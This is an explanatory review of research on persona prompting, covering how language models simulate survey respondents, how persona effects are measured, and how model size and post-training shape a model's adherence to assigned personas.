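# Persona Prompting and Model Capability: Do Stronger Language Models Hold or Resist an Assigned Persona?

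## How a persona prompt turns a language model into a survey respondent

Persona prompting means telling a large language model to answer as a described person, such as a retired teacher in Ohio or a young entrepreneur who likes risk. The description, or persona prompt, may consist of demographics, traits, values or a whole biography. Researchers give one model the same questionnaire under hundreds or thousands of such prompts and treat the pooled answers as those of a simulated population. They use these simulated people to pilot surveys, rerun classic experiments and populate social simulations. Language models have become far more capable since the practice began, and it is not obvious how this affects persona prompting. A stronger model might follow a description more closely, but it might also answer more like the assistant its developers trained, whoever the prompt describes.

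### One simulated interview

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To use the model as a survey respondent, a researcher has to write a text whose next token is an answer. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed template that states the persona in one line, describes a situation, gives two options labelled A and B, and ends with the word "Answer:". Four solved examples come before the real question, two with the answer A and two with the answer B.

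In an invented interview that follows this pattern, the persona is a 68-year-old retired teacher who goes to church every week. The question is whether shops should close on Sundays, with A for yes and B for no. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.56 to "A", 0.24 to "B", and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens. The researcher ignores the other tokens and rescales the rest, so the probability of a yes answer under this persona is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70.

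Studies differ in what they do with a 70% probability of "yes". Some keep the probability as it is. Some let the model draw an answer at random, so that a hundred runs give about seventy yeses. Others take the most probable option, as *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) does with a questionnaire about values. Under this last rule, a persona at 70% says yes every time and a persona at 40% says no every time, so a moderate difference becomes total disagreement before the answers are compared with any human data.

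Then comes the pooling, and someone has to decide which personas go into the pool. The model is a poor guide here, because the people whose writing fills the internet do not resemble most of the populations that social scientists study. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, got round this by borrowing their personas from real survey respondents. If B is a respondent's background and V an answer, the simulated share giving that answer is

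P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

The survey supplies P(B), the mix of people, and the language model supplies only P(V | B), the probability of each answer for a given person. Argyle and colleagues named this procedure "silicon sampling", and most of the later work builds on their 2023 paper in *Political Analysis*. Other papers had cited it more than 1,300 times by 2025, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025).

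Their model was GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. In the best-known of their three studies, they wrote a short first-person backstory for each respondent to the American National Election Studies, using up to ten facts such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. They ended it with a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability the model gave each candidate, adding together the probabilities of tokens that meant the same person, such as "Trump" and "Donald". The average probability of a Trump vote in 2016 was 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the real respondents. For 2020 the model overestimated his vote, at 0.472 compared with 0.412. When they rounded each probability to a single vote, simulated and real votes agreed for 87% of respondents in 2016 and 89% in 2020.

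Agreement reached 97% among strong partisans, but a backstory that contains the words "strong Republican" already makes the answer easy to predict. Among pure independents in 2020 it was 53%, close to chance, though Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. The method is still in use, although GPT-3 is long obsolete. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes the same kind of exercise with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, whose samples still diverged from the human ones.

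### Base models, assistants and default behaviour

Argyle and colleagues used a base model, GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. Most models that people use today have also gone through post-training, which turns them into assistants. In this stage, developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable replies (instruction tuning), and often then reinforce the replies that human or automatic graders prefer (reinforcement learning).

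A researcher has to write the persona differently for base models and post-trained models. Kovač and colleagues gave their base models the opening of a transcript that announced a conversation with Gandalf and let the models continue it. They simply told the post-trained models to be Gandalf.

Every model also has a default behaviour, which is how it answers when the prompt assigns no persona. Post-training shapes this default heavily and is a leading suspected cause when a model doesn't adopt its persona. Researchers can measure the default by running the interview without the persona lines. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked the model each question once with up to eight facts about a real American respondent and once without them, in the same answer format. A model's steerability is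 how far prompting can move its answers away from the default.

### The questionnaires

Real surveys seldom offer only yes or no. Many use Likert scales, which are ordered options that run, for example, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", and researchers turn the options into numbers so that they can average them. The model answers in almost the same way, but spreads its probability over five or six letters instead of two.

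Two psychological instruments recur in this research. One measures the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a version with 44 five-point items and scored each trait as the mean of a persona's answers to the items for that trait. Because a persona prompt can specify "high extraversion", researchers can check whether the extraversion score is high. This check measures persona adherence, which is how well the answers follow the traits in the prompt, whether or not any real person answers that way.

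The other instrument measures values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz divides human values into ten, which Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, arranges in a circle:

- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- achievement: personal success by social standards
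- power: control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability of self and society
- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms
- tradition: commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion
- benevolence: the welfare of the people one deals with often
- universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature

Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, and opposite values conflict. The theory is useful for checking a simulation because it predicts a whole pattern of scores. Among people, religiosity is usually associated most strongly with tradition and least with hedonism, and the association declines steadily from tradition to hedonism in both directions round the circle. If a simulated churchgoer scores high on both tradition and hedonism, the simulation is wrong, even though the tradition score alone looks fine.

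The 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) measures the ten values without naming them. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, for example one to whom it is important "to have a good time" (hedonism), and the respondent marks how similar that person is to them on a six-step scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Researchers subtract the respondent's own average from every answer and then average the items for each value, which gives a value profile of ten numbers. Because of the subtraction, the profile reflects only the order and spacing of the values, so a change of persona that raises every answer by one step leaves it unchanged.

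### Three measures of capability

Researchers measure a model's capability in at least three ways. The first is size, which usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The second is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains a common approximation of six operations per parameter per token of training text, two for running the model forward and four for working out corrections to the parameters. The third is the model's score on a benchmark, which is a test of, say, general knowledge or mathematics.

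These measures do not always rise in proportion. Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters trained on the same two trillion tokens, so the larger one took about ten times the compute. Alibaba's first Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters trained on 2.2 and 3 trillion tokens, so compute rose about fourteenfold for a similar increase in size. When Kovač and colleagues found that larger Qwen models held simulated values more steadily, they could not attribute this to size alone, because the larger models had also trained on more data. Argyle and colleagues had earlier found that size made little difference on their vote task, where a model with 6 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

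Comparing two released models is therefore a weak test of the effect of size. Taday Morocho and colleagues studied Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. Llama-2-13B has three times the parameters, but it is also almost two years older and comes from a different company, with different training text and post-training. Any of these differences could explain a gap in how the two models handle a persona.

The cleaner design is to train a family of models that differ as little as possible. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, used 85 models with the same architecture and training text, and varied the compute from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. These models are small and weak, with none above 12 billion parameters, so they added 35 released base models of up to 70 billion parameters from seven families, and summarised each model's results on more than a dozen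 benchmarks in a single score. The second comparison includes stronger models but can show only a correlation between benchmark scores and simulation quality. Neither comparison covers the post-trained assistants that many survey simulations use, which Ziems and colleagues excluded because post-training tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers.

### The persona effect, and four meanings of "resist"

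Back to the Sunday shops. Run the interview again with one change, so that the retired teacher never goes to church, and suppose the probability of a yes falls from 70% to 40%. The persona effect is the size of that change. Zhou and colleagues measure it in log odds. The odds of a yes are p / (1 − p), the log odds are the natural logarithm of that, and the persona effect is the difference between the two prompts:

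log(0.70 / 0.30) − log(0.40 / 0.60) = 0.85 − (−0.41) ≈ 1.25.

An effect of zero means that the attribute made no difference. Researchers measure the effect in log odds rather than percentage points because percentages are compressed near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log odds, while a rise from 89% to 99% is 2.5, because it cuts the share of "no" answers from 11% to 1%.

Suppose that a survey of real retired teachers finds 60% of the churchgoers and 52% of the others in favour. The difference in log-odds between the two groups is log(0.60 / 0.40) − log(0.52 / 0.48), or about 0.33. Church attendance multiplies the odds of a yes by 1.4 among the real teachers and by 3.5 in the model, so the model responds strongly to the persona but matches real people poorly. If the two groups are equally large, this mismatch doesn't show in the pooled results, where 55% of the simulated population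 and 56% of the real one are in favour.

Is this model resisting the persona? That depends on which of four things the word means.

Resistance could mean a small persona effect. If the model had answered yes 55% of the time under both prompts, the line about church attendance would have had no effect on that rate. By this standard, the model in the example does not resist at all.

A persona can also influence a model's answers at first and then fade. For example, the model might give 70% and 40% at the start of a conversation, but 57% and 53% after forty messages about chess. The effect, measured in log-odds, would fall from 1.25 to 0.16, and a researcher who asked only at the start would miss the change.

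A third kind of failure, persona collapse, can't be seen in any single pair of prompts. A model given a thousand personas who all attend church but differ in age, income, politics and hobbies may return much the same pattern of answers for nearly all of them. Church attendance still has its full effect, but the answers vary only as much as if they came from one or two people.

Human fit, the last of these, is how closely the simulated answers match those of the real people they stand for. The example fails here because its answers respond too strongly to the persona. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) scores human fit separately from adherence, with one test for whether the assigned traits show up in the answers and another for whether the spread of answers matches the human one.

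Some models pass one of these tests and fail another. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the Sunday-shops pattern in three model families on three American surveys, where party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in people's answers. In the personality tests of Xiao and colleagues, the models with the best adherence produced the most polarised populations. In every model whose scores correlated above 0.9 with the assigned trait levels, the "high" and "low" personas scored more than six standard deviations apart; psychologists call a gap of two huge.

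Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after post-training. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more to personas matched American survey answers less closely. The more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so some other effect of post-training may explain the worse match. Still, choosing the version with larger persona effects would have meant choosing the worse stand-in for the public in those six cases.

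## Do larger models change their answers more when given a persona?

On questionnaires, larger models usually move further from their default answers than smaller models from the same family, and more often in the direction the persona calls for. The increase with size is steepest among quite small models, is absent for some personas at every size, and may reverse when the questions have correct answers.

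### Personality questionnaires

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) is the fullest early comparison, though its models are now several generations old. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues tested 18 models, including Google's Flan-PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Before trying to change a model's personality, they checked whether its questionnaire scores were meaningful, because even a model that answers at random gets an extraversion score.

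The researchers gave each model two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, and 11 tests of related traits such as aggression and creativity. To get a spread of scores from a single model, they varied the text around each item. They combined 50 short, bland self-descriptions (such as "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") with five introductions to the item and five versions of the answer scale, for a total of 1,250 combinations. Each combination counted as one respondent, and the model answered every item separately, without seeing its other answers.

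Then they ran the checks that psychologists run on a new test:

- Reliability: do the items for one trait rise and fall together?
- Convergent validity: do respondents who score high on a trait in one questionnaire also score high on it in the other?
- Discriminant validity: is that correlation clearly stronger than the correlations between different traits, by at least 0.40 on average?
- Criterion validity: do the scores relate to other tests as they do in people, so that agreeable respondents report less aggression?

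The average convergent correlation was 0.69 for Flan-PaLM 8B, 0.87 for the 62B version and 0.90 for the 540B version, so most of the gain came between 8B and 62B. PaLM 62B, the base model without instruction tuning, scored 0.05. Meta's Llama 2 base models also scored about zero at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, while the chat versions scored 0.59 at the smallest size and about 0.8 at the other two.

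Size therefore helped only after post-training, at least with these prompts. The result may not hold for other kinds of prompts, because these were instructions ("respond in a way that matches this description"), whereas Argyle and colleagues gave their base model backstories to continue.

Serapio-García and colleagues built personas from 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. They added qualifiers like "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to set a trait to any of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the rank correlation between the prompted level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80, so most small models put the nine levels in roughly the right order.

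Only the larger models clearly separated an extremely quiet persona from an extremely talkative one. Scores run from 1 to 5, so the gap between the lowest and highest prompts can be at most 4 points. The gap averaged 3.67 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. The smallest models struggled to reach 2 points, while those with more than 62 billion active parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged at least 3.

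Setting all five traits at once was harder for every model. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt also set the other four. Scores for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still moved by 2.5 points or more on average, although Flan-PaLM 62B separated low from high extraversion better than the 540B version did. The five-trait results are probably more relevant to survey simulation, where a persona usually has many attributes.

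These are easy tests of persona adherence. The prompt describes someone extremely talkative, and the model then answers a questionnaire item about whether that person is the life of the party. A model can pass by recognising near-synonyms, which wouldn't be enough to work out what a retired teacher thinks about Sunday trading.

### Steering from a skewed default

The gap between scores under the lowest and highest prompts also doesn't account for the model's default score. A model that is agreeable by default can't become much more agreeable, so anyone who ignores its default will mistake a small increase for resistance to the persona.

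*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measures how far prompts move a model relative to its starting point. Its three-step procedure uses 32 dimensions, such as agreeableness, political liberalism and the belief that the end justifies the means, each with a set of statements for and against.

1. Ask the model, without a persona, whether it would say various statements from both sides. Its yes and no answers give an estimate of how often it leans the positive way, with some uncertainty around it. This is its base profile.
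2. Put one or more statements from one side into the prompt as principles that the model abides by, and ask about other statements on the same dimension.
3. Compare both sets of answers with an extreme profile, in which every answer goes the intended way.

The steerability index is the distance that the principles moved the model towards that extreme, as a share of the whole range:

index = (distance from default to extreme − distance from steered answers to extreme) / (distance between the two extremes)

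The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If we reduce each profile to a single number, the distance is the difference between the two numbers. Suppose a model gives the agreeable answer 80% of the time by default, 90% with agreeable principles in the prompt and 30% with disagreeable ones. The upward index is (0.20 − 0.10) / 1 = 0.10, and the downward index is (0.80 − 0.30) / 1 = 0.50. If the agreeable principles had instead lowered the rate to 75%, the upward index would have been −0.05.

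A skewed default accounts for much of why the model in the example looks five times as steerable downwards as upwards. The model could rise by at most 0.20 but fall by up to 0.80. The formula divides by the whole range, not by the room available in each direction, so a skewed default caps the index in one direction. Some real asymmetry remains, because the model moved 50% of the available distance upwards and 63% downwards.

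Miehling and colleagues found considerable skew. The default openness of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was almost entirely at one end of the range, and models tended to move further in the negative direction than in the positive one.

Their paper concludes from six small 2024 models that larger models are more steerable. With one principle in the prompt, the average upward index was 0.10 for Phi-3-mini and 0.23 for the larger Phi-3-medium. For IBM's Granite models, it rose from 0.05 at 7 billion parameters to 0.12 at 13 billion, but the downward index hardly changed (0.16 and 0.15). Llama 3 8B, at 0.22 upwards and 0.56 downwards, moved much further than the larger Granite in both directions. On these numbers, model family matters at least as much as size.

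### Political personas

Newer comparisons mostly measure political attitudes. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions and places a respondent on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave the test to seven post-trained models under 200,000 synthetic personas, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach and a French filmmaker, and measured how much of the two-axis map the answers covered.

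Coverage rose from 35% to 49% between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and from 14% to 37% between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. But a few outlying personas can add a lot of coverage. The average distance of a Llama persona from the centre of its group fell slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45 points, so the larger Llama's extra coverage seems to come from some outlying personas rather than a wider spread among typical ones. In Qwen, the average distance rose from 0.76 to 1.28 points.

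The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" to every persona. This moved Llama 3.1 8B 4.5 points to the right and 3.7 points towards authoritarian answers, while the 70B model moved 4.7 and 7.2 points. In Qwen2.5, the shifts grew from 1.6 and 1.4 points in the smaller model to 5.6 and 6.9 in the larger one.

When given the label "left-libertarian", Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.8 points to the right on economics, and two of the other three small models also moved right. All three large models moved left, as the label implies. Measuring only the size of the change would have shown a strong persona effect in Qwen2.5 7B, even though the model moved in the wrong direction.

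Bernardelle and colleagues warn against inferring a general scaling law from so few models. They also ran a small check on GPT-5.1, whose answers shifted in broadly the same directions, but OpenAI does not publish the model's size.

Two sizes per family cannot show the shape of the trend. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes each of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, in 14 languages, with hundreds of variations in wording and format. They also reversed the order of the options and of the answer keys, so a habit of picking the first option would cancel out. For each persona, they measured the share of answers that pointed in the assigned direction, where 0.50 is chance.

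| Model | Libertarian-left persona, social questions | Authoritarian-left persona, economic questions | Authoritarian-left persona, social questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
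| Qwen 3 32B | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

Gemma 3 1B answers at chance level under every persona. Its scores stay near the center of the political map, but this isn't resistance to the personas, because its answers have no detectable connection to the content of the propositions. Above that size, the effect of a persona grows steeply and then levels off, at least in Gemma, where most of the increase comes between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B has an economic score of −2.7 by default, +6.9 with a laissez-faire persona and −7.4 with a Marxist one.

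Default answers also vary with model size. Without a persona, 50% of Gemma 3 1B's economic answers lean left, compared with 71% for the 27B model. The larger model is also easier to move away from its default, so a strong default lean does not by itself make a model hard to steer.

Richer descriptions of the persona pushed the larger models further towards the extremes. Below 8 billion parameters they made no difference.

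The authoritarian, left-wing persona in the right-hand column of the table is the exception. Models given this persona give left-wing economic answers, and larger models do so more reliably, but model size makes almost no difference to their answers on social questions. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. It can give authoritarian answers, since 81% of its social answers were authoritarian when the persona was authoritarian and right-wing. A search found refusals in only 0.04% of the written explanations on social questions, so refusals do not explain the result. Debevc and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the training text, the post-training or how the test defines "authoritarian".

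Another 2026 comparison, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues), found no clear increase in persona effects with model size. The models read scenarios in which governments restricted a right, for example by tracking people in hurricane shelters with electronic wristbands, and wrote a paragraph on whether this was acceptable. GPT-4.1 rated each paragraph from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). One persona was a "staunch defender" of individual rights and the other of government authority. Steerability was the difference between the average ratings under the two personas, with a maximum of 4.

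In English the gap averaged 3.10 across eleven models, though it varied a lot between developers. To test the effect of size, Samway and colleagues ran Qwen 3 from 8 to 235 billion parameters, Gemma 3 from 4 to 27 billion and Mistral from 12 to 123 billion. The pattern within each family was broadly similar at every size, and Gemma was always highly steerable. They do not rule out an effect of scale. Their study is one of the few to test models well above 70 billion parameters, although the largest Qwen 3 uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token.

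Gemma 3 4B barely follows a persona on the Political Compass but readily follows one on human rights. The personas probably explain part of the difference. A model told to put public safety "above all else" can easily tell how to answer when a government restricts a right for the sake of public safety. If small models already shift their answers most of the way, larger models can't shift theirs much further.

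The answer format probably matters too. The models in the human-rights study wrote paragraphs, while the main Political Compass experiment read the answer from the probabilities of single letters or digits. Small models are worse at answering in that format. When Debevc and colleagues let the models write first and choose an option afterwards, the choice matched the written stance in 75% of cases for Gemma 3 1B, 88% for Gemma 3 4B, and at least 90% for the other main models. Persona effects may therefore appear to grow with model size partly because larger models are better at choosing the option that matches their stance.

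Larger models may also respond more to a persona partly because they match it to words in the material they are shown. *Persona Lenses* (2026) gave personas with different interests to vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, and measured how far the personas diverged on generated web pages. For an interest in sports, the difference grew from 0.08 in a model with 4 billion parameters to 0.30 in one with 32 billion. About 70% of the larger model's effect disappeared when topic names were removed from the pages, so much of it apparently came from this matching. The study is only indirect evidence about surveys, but questionnaire items also tend to name their topic.

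### Questions with correct answers

A persona should change a model's opinions but not its answer to a sum, unless the persona is bad at arithmetic. Two studies suggest that on tasks with fixed answers like this, persona effects are smaller in larger models. However, both studies altered the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text) instead of using a persona prompt, so their results are only indirect evidence about persona prompting.

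In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified artificial neurons that are more active on text expressing a trait than on text expressing its opposite, then boosted or suppressed them while the model worked on standard benchmarks. They tested the high and low ends of all five personality traits in five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On a test of following instructions, the effect was large at every size. On multi-step reasoning and school mathematics, the effect peaked at 7 billion parameters and fell to little more than noise at 14 billion.

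The rise up to 7 billion parameters is partly an artefact. The smallest model solved 14% of the mathematics problems without steering, so it had little accuracy to lose, while the 7B model solved 82%. This does not explain the fall at 14 billion, because that model solved 90% and had the most accuracy to lose. However, the fall appears in only one model, at the end of the range.

It is also unclear whether these are effects of personality. In the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues compared, average scores rose for instruction following and fell for one set of reasoning tasks under all ten conditions. Raising extraversion and lowering it both made reasoning worse, as one would expect from an intervention that simply disturbs the model.

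In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B towards traits such as humorous or impolite while the models wrote short answers to school questions. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The average shift in quality was 0.172 for the 4B model and 0.021 for the 32B model, where no trait had a statistically significant effect. Steering the 4B model towards either "serious" or "humorous" lowered the quality of its answers. Both models received the same nominal steering strength, which may disturb a large model less than a small one. When the two models graded answers instead of writing them, steering changed the average grade by at most 0.03 in either model.

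The breakdown by subject is more informative than the overall figure. On English questions, many of which ask for interpretation, the shift was 0.261 in the smaller model and 0.105 in the larger. On science questions, it was 0.070 and 0.010. The larger model's shift was therefore about 40% of the smaller model's in English but only 14% in science, which is consistent with larger models being especially resistant to changing correct answers.

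The evidence that larger models show stronger persona effects on self-descriptions and attitudes comes from prompts, while the evidence that they show weaker effects on tasks with correct answers comes from altered activations. The kind of question could explain this difference, since a larger model is usually better at inferring what a described person would say and also more confident in its factual answers. But the kind of intervention differs too, and could also explain it.

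Debevc and colleagues come closest to separating them, because they also had their prompted political personas label hate speech, a task with an answer key. Personas that moved a model by several points on the Political Compass had modest effects on this task. The choice of ideology and the wording of the persona each shifted the average predicted probability of hate speech by between 0.02 and 0.14. So the contrast between attitude questions and tasks with an answer key does appear with prompts, but this comparison does not settle whether it widens as models grow.

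Larger models could show a clearly smaller drop in accuracy even if a persona shifted the log odds of their answers just as much. The persona effect of 1.25 in log odds from the Sunday-shops example would lower the probability of an answer from 50% to 22%, but from 99% only to 97%. Larger models are closer to 99% on questions with correct answers. Neither activation study reports its effects in log odds, so we can't tell from either one whether the persona had a weaker effect or the model gave its original answer with a higher probability. A better test would use the same persona prompts on several sizes of one model, with both attitude and factual questions, and record the log odds for both.

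The result would matter to survey researchers because surveys measure knowledge as well as opinion. If a large model gives the correct answer under almost any persona, the population it simulates will answer more factual questions correctly than the public does, even if its opinions vary convincingly.

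## How post-training and default behaviour limit a persona

Post-training both helps and hinders persona prompting. It teaches a model to follow instructions, which is probably why the chat versions of Llama 2 gave coherent personality scores when the base versions didn't. But it also gives the model a default character, the helpful and even-tempered assistant, and a questionnaire can measure an assigned persona only if the persona displaces that default.

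A base model has no single character for a persona to displace, since it will write a pirate's next line or a priest's depending on the preceding text. Developers then post-train the model on conversations in which one kind of speaker gives all the replies. Researchers have begun to look for this speaker inside the model to see how much of it remains when the prompt assigns a different persona.

### The Assistant Axis

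At each layer, a model's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses this representation to map the characters that three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play.

1. They listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with five prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what one thinks of people who take credit for others' work.
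2. The model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A second model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers dropped the replies that didn't play it.
3. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over the remaining replies, so that each role became a point (or two points, if the model sometimes played it only partly).
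4. Principal component analysis then found the direction in which these points differed most, the direction that accounted for most of the remaining differences, and so on.

Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards one end and reviewers and consultants towards the other. When the models answered the questions as themselves, their activations fell about 3% of the way in from the consultants' end. On the next nine directions, the activations fell well inside the range.

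Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages:

axis = mean activation of default replies − mean activation of fully played roles.

To check that this direction affects behaviour, they added or subtracted it while the models replied. They used 50 roles near the assistant's end, such as lawyer and researcher, which the models usually adopted while still calling themselves an AI. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When it was steered away from the assistant's end, it said it came from São Paulo. These half-adopted roles are the ones that matter for simulated populations, because survey samples include lawyers and researchers far more often than characters such as ghosts.

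The map also suggests which personas are furthest from the default assistant. In Llama 3.3, "teacher" is among the five roles whose activations are most similar to the default, while the least similar include the fool, the hoarder and the zealot. The retired teacher in the Sunday-shops example would therefore start close to the assistant. A realistic population also needs some petty or impulsive people, and if distance from the assistant makes a persona harder to play, the simulation will get them wrong more often. Lu and colleagues did not test this on questionnaires.

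At least part of the axis exists before post-training. In the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the same texts produced nearly the same main directions as in the post-trained version. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The assistant seems to be built largely from helpful human characters that the model had already learned from its training text.

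A model also moves along the axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Helping with coding and writing kept the model near its default, but therapy-like conversations and discussions of its own nature moved it far from it. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) covers much longer coding sessions with 23 models and reports substantial drift in some of them.

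In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Bounded tasks and technical questions kept the model near the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

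This complicates survey simulation. A persona prompt resembles a request for a particular voice, but a questionnaire item with six lettered options is a tightly bounded task. The question format may therefore pull a model back towards its default just when the researcher records the answer. I know of no direct test of this in the work on the axis, which used open questions.

### What a persona leaves in place

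In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether a persona replaces the assistant or is only added on top of it. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a small number of active "features", many of them interpretable. They sent emotional messages to Gemma 3 4B without a persona and with each of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and also had it write stories with characters.

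They then kept only the features that separated these settings and had a clear effect on the text. At a middle layer, the assistant shared 44 of these features with the personas and 7 with the story characters. The gap was similar at an earlier layer (30 and 1) and a later one (24 and 4). The personas thus kept a core of the assistant's features and added their own style and subject matter, while the story characters mostly lacked that core. Gemma 3 4B is a small model, though Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings on Llama 3.1 8B. It would be interesting to test whether a character in a story shows less of the default on a questionnaire than a model told "You are Jane".

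Values show a similar mixture. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values models express unprompted with the same values expressed when prompted. They had models reply twice to 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, once with no standing instructions and once with a profile such as "You value Stimulation" and a definition of that value. For each of Schwartz's ten values, they subtracted the average activation of replies that did not express the value from the average of those that did. They did this separately for each set of replies, which gave two vectors per value, **v**ᵢ for intrinsic (unprompted) expression and **v**ₚ for prompted expression.

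The two vectors for a value pointed partly the same way, and adding either one to a model's activations raised its expression of that value. To isolate what was specific to unprompted expression, Han and colleagues removed the overlap:

**v**ᵢ − [(**v**ᵢ · **v**ₚ) / (**v**ₚ · **v**ₚ)] **v**ₚ

Swapping the two vectors isolates what is specific to the prompt. The part specific to unprompted expression made the wording of replies more varied, while the part specific to prompted expression made the model follow instructions more closely in general, even on translation tasks unrelated to the value.

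A prompt that assigns tradition to a persona activates something about tradition and also something about following instructions. The model may therefore treat an assigned party partly as an instruction, which could be one reason simulated partisans are more partisan than real ones. This explanation is a guess, because Han and colleagues did not compare their models with human respondents.

### Training on one side of a disagreement

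In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether post-training causes models to resist personas, which studies of finished models can't show. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each end of six dimensions, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to always choose that end. At intervals during training, they checked which answer the model gave by default, whether it followed an instruction to answer from either end, and whether it could tell which answer belonged to which end.

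With instruction tuning, the models began giving the trained answer to nearly all the neutral questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This held even for questions about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. Steerability towards the opposite end declined as training continued and was close to zero in the final versions of Llama 3.1. The models' ability to recognise the opposing answer usually fell at a similar rate. Only a small share of the failures came from models refusing to give an answer they could still recognise.

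Preference training has the same tendency, and the mathematics shows why. If r is the reward for an answer and β sets how strongly training pursues reward over staying close to the base model, the ideal trained model gives each answer the probability

p(answer) ∝ p_base(answer) · exp(β · r).

A slight majority among graders can lead the model to give one answer almost every time. If the base model is split evenly between two answers and graders give one of them 0.1 more reward, then with β = 10 the odds of that answer rise by a factor of e, and the model gives it 73% of the time. With β = 50, the odds rise by a factor of about 148, and the model gives it more than 99% of the time.

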